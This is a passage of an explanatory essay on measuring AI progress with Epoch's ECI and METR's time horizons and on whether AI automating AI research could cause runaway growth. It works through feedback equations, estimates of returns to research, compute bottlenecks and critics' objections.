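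Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores before 2023 are very uncertain. Later scores also have wide margins of error. GPT-4's score of 126, for example, could be anywhere from 115 to 133. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new statistical method that Epoch adopted in November 2026 to estimate these margins better.

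The other widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

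The table shows both measures for some leading models. The ECI scores come from Epoch and the time horizons from Lee, except for those of Claude Mythos Preview. Its ECI score is an outside estimate reported by Todd, which may be slightly too high. Its time horizon is METR's figure, as given by the website Globaia.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 119 | 30 seconds |
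| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | about 17 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40% from October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time only from seven months to five. The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on when the analyst assumes the faster trend began and which models come after that date.

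### The ceiling of the test

The last two horizons in the table are much less reliable than the others. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails, and the longest in its suite take people about 30 hours. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

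Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers would give up a month for it. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR extended the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

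The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not affect the growth rate because all the horizons would change by the same proportion. The growth rate could be distorted, however, if METR hired better programmers for the harder tasks.

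METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and the human completion times come from people who were new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day. Real work is messier, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of task, so they do not show that METR measured anything wrongly, but they are a good reason not to read its horizons as a forecast of when AI will do a researcher's job.

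### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the trend by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The simplest curve was a straight line. The second used one line for reasoning models such as o1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and another line for all other models. The third was a line with a single bend, placed wherever it fitted the data best. The other five were smooth curves that bend upwards, including a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

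A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models only, compared the curve's predictions with later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the prediction error over the following six months.

Progress on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across those three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times steeper. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for that kind of work. But the WeirdML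 data start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed a break in the trend.

The hyperbola did not fit best overall, but the study doesn't rule it out. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves also fitted well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but its data ended in March 2025, when few reasoning models existed.

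### Why a break in the trend is not a singularity

A linear trend that speeds up once and then continues at a constant rate never becomes infinite. If ECI used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 15, it will gain 150 points in ten years instead of 80. Hyperbolic growth keeps accelerating, so a single speed-up, however large, cannot show that a trend is hyperbolic.

The 2024 break probably came about because developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a computer can check, and to let models work for longer on each question. Human researchers developed these methods when coding agents were too weak to help much, so this break, too, probably had little to do with AI improving AI. The gains are largest in programming and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, and Epoch warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have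 sped up as much.

The faster pace may not last. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the computing budget, so developers could expand it many times over without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction, it will be able to grow only as fast as the whole budget, and that in 2026 or 2027 the time horizon will go back to doubling every seven months. Because of the fast years, models would still have horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given them.

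### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

On Anthropic's own version of ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, which at first looked like the start of another acceleration. But outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's scale. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. In November, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, though it had doubts about the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

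The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. When each company's ECI scores are viewed separately, only OpenAI's models show the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic's show one of about the same size in late 2025, and the delay may be because Anthropic reached large-scale reinforcement learning later. Each company's rate of improvement has about doubled once, and neither's has quadrupled. The data for each company are sparse, but the pattern seems to me too precise to dismiss. It would mean that the same change happened at the two companies at different times, not that the industry sped up twice.

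OpenAI's data suggest the opposite. They concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it undergoes any reinforcement learning. The tester gives the model text it has never seen, records the probability it assigned to each fragment that came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls progress on perplexity "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI".

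In that post, OpenAI gave the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct fragment of code rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

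The sevenfold acceleration may reflect a backlog of research being cleared rather than the beginning of an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. If this explanation is right, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small.

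Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Only the slopes are comparable, because each company tests on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137. Loss therefore doesn't capture most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

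### Twice as fast in which units?

For 2026, one measure of OpenAI's models shows progress becoming seven times faster, while ECI shows no break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that the measures differ because models vary in how much they gain from writing a long answer, while loss tests only one fragment at a time. Even if this is right, it would not show which measure better reflects what people mean by progress.

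Nobody knows whether an ECI point is the same size everywhere on the scale, as a kilometre is everywhere on a road, so it is unclear what "twice as fast" means for ECI. Setting two models at 130 and 150 fixes the numbers, but it does not show that going from 140 to 150 is as hard, or as useful, as going from 130 to 140. In the formula above, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a constant, so the odds grow exponentially, and therefore accelerate, even when ECI rises steadily.

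Time horizons have the same problem, although measuring them in hours makes them look more solid. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

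In the table, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy stretch, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6, in a harder stretch. The easy stretch therefore does not explain the 2024 acceleration. Measured by difficulty, the speed-up was probably larger than it appears on METR's graph, although the Opus 4.6 figure is too uncertain to say by how much.

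The most useful measure for assessing an intelligence explosion would be how much more research effort it takes to double the efficiency of AI software again. Neither ECI nor the time horizon measures that, so faster growth in either could mean that improvements are getting easier to find, or only that laboratories are spending more to find them.

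## Could AI that improves AI set off runaway progress?

Better AI can find improvements faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress runs away depends on which effect is larger. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary computer that runs one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. The same computer can then run two researchers.

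Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and any number of them will fit within eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

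### The feedback equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation, which they adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = k · I^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it can do on a given amount of hardware. I is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that has become four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same research effort.

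While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can add staff and equipment. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I, and letting k absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually combine the exponents λ and β into a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is hyperbolic, which is runaway progress. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

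We can't tell which of these would happen from Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine. *Why AI may not foom* turns Chalmers's proportionality thesis into an equation of this kind and gets ordinary exponential growth. Under that equation, machines could keep designing better machines forever without the doubling time getting shorter.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. If software improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

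### A worked example

If software efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, their continuous growth rates are ln 3 (1.10) and ln 2 (0.69), and the ratio of the two, r, is about 1.6. If λ is 1, β is 0.63. Once AI takes over the research, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.37, or 1.29, so the next doubling takes about 23% less time.

If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next ones take 0.77, 0.60, 0.46 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.4 units. If the first doubling took two months, the idealised curve would go to infinity in just under nine months.

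Suppose instead that research effort had quadrupled each year. Then r is about 0.8, and progress slows gently, with each doubling taking about a fifth longer than the last. A thousandfold gain would take 26 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 4.1 times in the runaway case. If the first doubling took two months, the thousandfold gain would take a little over four years instead of eight months.

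Crowding makes both cases less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.6, each doubling takes only 12% less time than the last, and the curve diverges after 8.3 times as long as the first doubling took, instead of 4.4 times.

### Why the choice of inputs decides the answer

The two cases in the example have the same rate of progress and differ only in how fast research effort grew, but research effort is hard to define. Imagine a laboratory that doubles its staff, quadruples the computing power it uses for experiments and triples its software efficiency in a year. An analyst who counts only staff as research effort gets an r of 1.6, while one who counts only computing power gets 0.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. If salaries make up a third of the budget and computing power the rest, effort grew about 3.2-fold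 and r is 0.95. Depending on how effort is measured, the same year can therefore imply runaway progress (1.6), a clear slowdown (0.8) or nearly exponential growth (0.95).

The value of r depends as much on how progress is measured as on how effort is measured. The table shows r for several combinations of the two. The threefold rate is an older estimate by Ho and colleagues, the sixfold rate is their newer one, and the tenfold rate is a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of a model's development.

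| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Effort doubles each year | Effort triples | Effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses threefold for both, which puts r exactly on the dividing line. It cites estimates that the number of staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These figures are too rough to show which side of the line r is on.

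### What researchers have estimated

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho that developed new ways to estimate r. Their most relevant result is for image recognition. They measured how quickly training became more efficient between 2012 and 2022, and estimated research effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. With λ at 1, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last if r were 0.8, and a third less time if r were 2.4.

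They also estimated r for four other kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Of these, only image recognition and reinforcement learning use the kind of neural network behind today's AI, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than in computing power. The image recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends on how many copies a laboratory can run. Eth and Davidson reply that the computing power needed for training and for running systems has fallen at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, it halved every 16 months for training and every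 15 months for running the system.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, then adjust the estimate upwards. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Improvements after the main training stage might double r, and new abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, though they stress that the true value could be lower or higher.

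An analyst who adjusts the estimates upward to count more kinds of progress should also count the effort that produced them, which in the first table means moving to the right as well as down. Laboratories improved reinforcement learning, for example, by putting many more people and chips into it. The count of published authors probably understates effort too, since it leaves out the growth of computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the data behind r are weak and that counting computing power as an input can push r below 1. I take the estimates to show that runaway progress is possible, not that it is likely.

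### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In nearly every field economists have studied, β is well above zero. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was not growing faster.

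If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a machine that is better at research may still make slower progress. This is one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*.

That is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would follow automatically, but it does not settle the question. In Bloom and colleagues' own chip example, ideas became much harder to find, yet each doubling of research effort still produced several doublings of performance. Chip density doubled about twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r for chips was about 5. Davidson's earlier estimates, based on the price of computing power and research spending, are similar, at about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips since 2006.

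In the American economy, by contrast, research effort grew by about 4% a year while productivity grew by 1% to 2%, which makes r somewhere between a quarter and a half. Automating AI research will produce a burst of progress that soon fades if the field resembles the economy as a whole, but diminishing returns will not be enough to stop an acceleration if it resembles chip design. The estimates for software fall between these two cases.

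An explosion requires r to be above 1 and AI to do nearly all the research. Chip design had an r of 5, and it would have run away if faster chips had supplied the researchers for the next generation. But people designed the chips, and their number grew slowly, so growth was only exponential for half a century.

### How much progress before it hits a limit?

r cannot stay above 1 forever, because any fixed stock of hardware has some best possible software, and r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. An explosion would begin to slow once r fell below 1, which might happen well before AI reached that limit.

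*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that the limit on software efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It treats each order of magnitude as equal to about a year of recent progress. Even at the bottom of the range, software would become a million times as efficient.

To show what a million-fold gain might mean, Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A laboratory might begin with 30,000 AI systems doing research, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After the gain, it would have 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and much more capable than any human expert.

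In the worked example with an r of 1.6, a million-fold gain takes 20 doublings and a gain of 16 orders of magnitude takes 53. But both would be complete within 4.4 times the length of the first doubling, because the later doublings take almost no time. As long as r stays high, the limit determines how much progress an explosion brings but barely affects how long it lasts. If r falls steadily on the way to the limit, the later progress takes up most of the time, and the explosion is slower as well as smaller.

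The estimate of the limit is little more than informed guesswork. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers called these figures "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their model. He thought a wider range would make both very dramatic and small explosions more likely.

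The human brain provides a rough check on the estimate. Eth and Davidson assume that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation. Matching the brain's efficiency would provide only two of the six orders of magnitude at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. The rest would have to come from learning more efficiently than the brain does, or from starting with a model that took far more computation to train. Neither is impossible. Evolution did not search for the best possible learner, so a more efficient one could exist, but the comparison is not evidence that a million-fold gain is available.

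### The time it takes to go round the loop

The feedback equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Someone has to think of a better method, test it, train a model with it and put that model to work before the model can help with the next step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes the conditions for a true singularity.

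If every generation of AI takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements, however large, cannot add up to infinity. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. Each generation's duration must therefore shrink towards zero, fast enough that the total time stays finite. If it does, even a small fixed gain in each generation is enough to produce a singularity.

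Generation times vary widely. A new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades, a better training method takes months, and a change to the software around a finished model might take seconds. But the fastest loops can improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own tools without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful changes. Ord therefore expects the overall generation time to reach a minimum.

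This rules out a literal singularity but not very fast progress. Ord suggests that AI progress might start as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as machines take over, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

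Ord also shows that a few years of evidence cannot settle whether a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept to this pattern, it would still never become infinite. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but the outcome also depends on how r changes later and how short the generation time can get.

### Is today's loop too weak?

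Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI takes over all AI research. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam (2026), a technologist and science fiction writer, examines the feedback from AI improving AI today. He calculates that it is five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to improve very rapidly by the standards of other technologies.

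Naam's diagram of the loop links to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which multiplies three numbers:

loop strength = r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency)

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if staff and computing power don't grow. The model sets r at 1. The last number is about 6.5, based on how ECI scores have risen with training compute, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the product to reach 1, each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Doubling efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which is the same dividing line as in the example with the papers.

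The model estimates the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. On these figures, the loop would need to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

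Less generous assumptions lead to a shortfall like Naam's. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a speed-up of only 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Speeding up staff also raises only part of research effort, because experiments need computing power too. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold speed-up in their work raises the total by 59%, and a twofold speed-up raises it by 26%. The loop would then have to be between 5 and 11 times as strong to make up the shortfall. Naam may have reached his range differently, but these figures show it is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

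However, the calculation is very sensitive to r. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be high enough, but the lower estimates, of about 1.5% to 3% per point, would still be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a good deal. If the benefit per point rose steadily from zero, the latest point would have added about 17%, which is above even the original 15% threshold.

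A more basic reply is that today's loop is a poor guide to a fully automated one. At present, a better model makes human researchers somewhat faster, and they remain the scarce resource. Once AI can do all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers, as the feedback equation assumes. Automating the last tasks that need people could therefore make the loop several times stronger without any change in r. Naam's figure is good evidence that runaway progress has not begun, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if Clark's forecast of AI research without human involvement came true.

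METR (2026), two of whose researchers helped write the economics paper, calls its calculation "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. Each improvement helps researchers find the next, and the extra gains add up even as they shrink. In the economics paper's model, leaving aside growth in training compute, a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be with no feedback. A loop with a fifth of the strength needed to sustain itself would make progress only 25% faster.

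Laboratories may need AI's help just to maintain the present pace, as Naam suggests. They cannot triple their research effort every year indefinitely. If growth in staff and computing power slowed from tripling to doubling each year, and r were 1, software efficiency would also double instead of tripling unless AI made up the difference. AI could then do a growing share of the research while progress continued at the same rate.

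### Would one slow part hold back the rest?

Thorstad also objects that AI might speed up most parts of AI research without speeding up the whole by much, because the slowest parts limit overall progress. This is essentially Amdahl's law, and the simple equation doesn't account for it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how limits on what AI can improve could turn an explosion into a brief spurt. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from steps that AI can improve and half from steps that it cannot. Even if AI cut the cost of the first half to nothing, efficiency would only double. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. During the spurt, progress could look exactly like the beginning of an explosion, and measured returns could be well above 1.

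Eth and Davidson answer that people would move to the tasks AI still could not do. If AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put all their time into the remaining 5%, which would get twenty times as much human attention as before. This would help when the slow part needs more thought, but not when it is a physical process or an experiment that takes a fixed time. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against runaway progress that still depends on people or slow experiments.

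Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in fields such as chess. If the same is true of AI research, even a rapid rise in software efficiency might make AI only gradually more intelligent.

But whether progress in chess is linear depends on the measure. Players' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but as Ord points out, the rating scale is logarithmic. As with ECI, a steady rise in the score means exponential growth in the odds of success. The feedback equation avoids this problem by measuring software by how much research it can do, not by how intelligent it is. This also limits what the equation can predict, because a millionfold increase in AI research need not produce an AI that is a million times as intelligent in any ordinary sense.

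Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts that growth will accelerate over a long period needs strong evidence. The estimates of r do not provide evidence that strong. They would support a prediction of a few years' progress in one year much better than a prediction of 16 orders of magnitude.

### Can intelligence improve itself in isolation?

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of a mind that makes itself more intelligent on its own. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation as well as a brain. Very intelligent people do not design people more intelligent than themselves. Science is already a system that improves its own tools, and Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear even though its resources have grown exponentially.

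Comparing AI with people overlooks that even a brilliant scientist cannot copy her brain a million times, run it faster or test changes to it overnight, as she could with software. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* makes a similar reply to the physicist David Deutsch, who wrote that AI would not be fundamentally new because the world already has billions of human minds. Human minds are slow to train and hard to coordinate, whereas developers can run as many identical copies of a trained model as their hardware allows.

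The history of science is better evidence, but mostly about β. Science had diminishing returns, but it also lacked a closed loop. Better microscopes and computers helped scientists make discoveries but did not produce proportionally more scientists. We therefore cannot infer from science's slow progress what would happen if each discovery enlarged the research workforce.

Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. An AI cannot learn surgery or diplomacy by improving its own code, because it needs practice or records of people's practice. In a 2019 paper, Chollet also defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than skill itself. By that definition, an AI might become superb at the tasks in its training without becoming much more intelligent.

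The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers objections of this kind in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research has goals that a computer can check and that also reflect general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second is close to Chollet's own definition of intelligence. Methods invented for one task also tend to work on others. The transformer was invented to translate text and now generates images too, and methods that taught models to reason about school mathematics proved useful in many other fields.

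Patel's answer on data is less complete. He cites his study with Han, in which better data explained more of the progress in early training than better model designs did. The improvements came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers, and presumably automated ones, can do without expertise in the subject matter. But filtering works only on knowledge that someone has already written down, so it would not supply the experience that a surgeon gets from operating. Developers may also be able to gain from filtering only once.

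*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for both possibilities because, like Chalmers, it distinguishes self-amplifying abilities from others. Only the abilities needed for AI research have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could rapidly get better at programming and mathematics while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to test. If Patel is right, a more efficient learning method found in this way would soon extend the gains to everything else. On Chollet's view, the system would still have to learn most things from experience, only as fast as it could get that experience from the world.

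## Would limited computing power hold it back?

The feedback equation counts only researchers, but researchers, human or artificial, also need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory that suddenly automated all its thinking would still have the same number of chips. Whether progress could keep accelerating anyway depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Why AI research needs experiments

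No theory reliably predicts which changes will improve a neural network, so researchers test a change by training one model with it and another without it. Experiments like these use most of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

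Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then for the whole process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

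The law assumes that the project still needs the same experiments. A laboratory with almost unlimited capacity for thought would probably plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer bad ones. Economists account for such changes with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

### Two formulas for the same laboratory

Ryan Greenblatt suggests one such formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

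rate of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under the formula, ten times the labour on the same chips gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. A thousand times the labour gives about 45 times the progress, and progress has no upper limit in the formula. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give between 2 and 5 times the progress for ten times the labour. He trusts the formula only while the inputs grow less than about thirtyfold.

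This is the speed of research into better methods, not of AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those runs larger. So employees who worked four times as fast would make research 2.15 times as fast but AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar adjustment and estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

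Other researchers use a formula with a fixed elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. With equal weight on both inputs, the formula is:

rate of progress = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

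If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for the half-and-half project. Ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double its speed. Greenblatt's formula corresponds to a σ of exactly 1. The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour grows and the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
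|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

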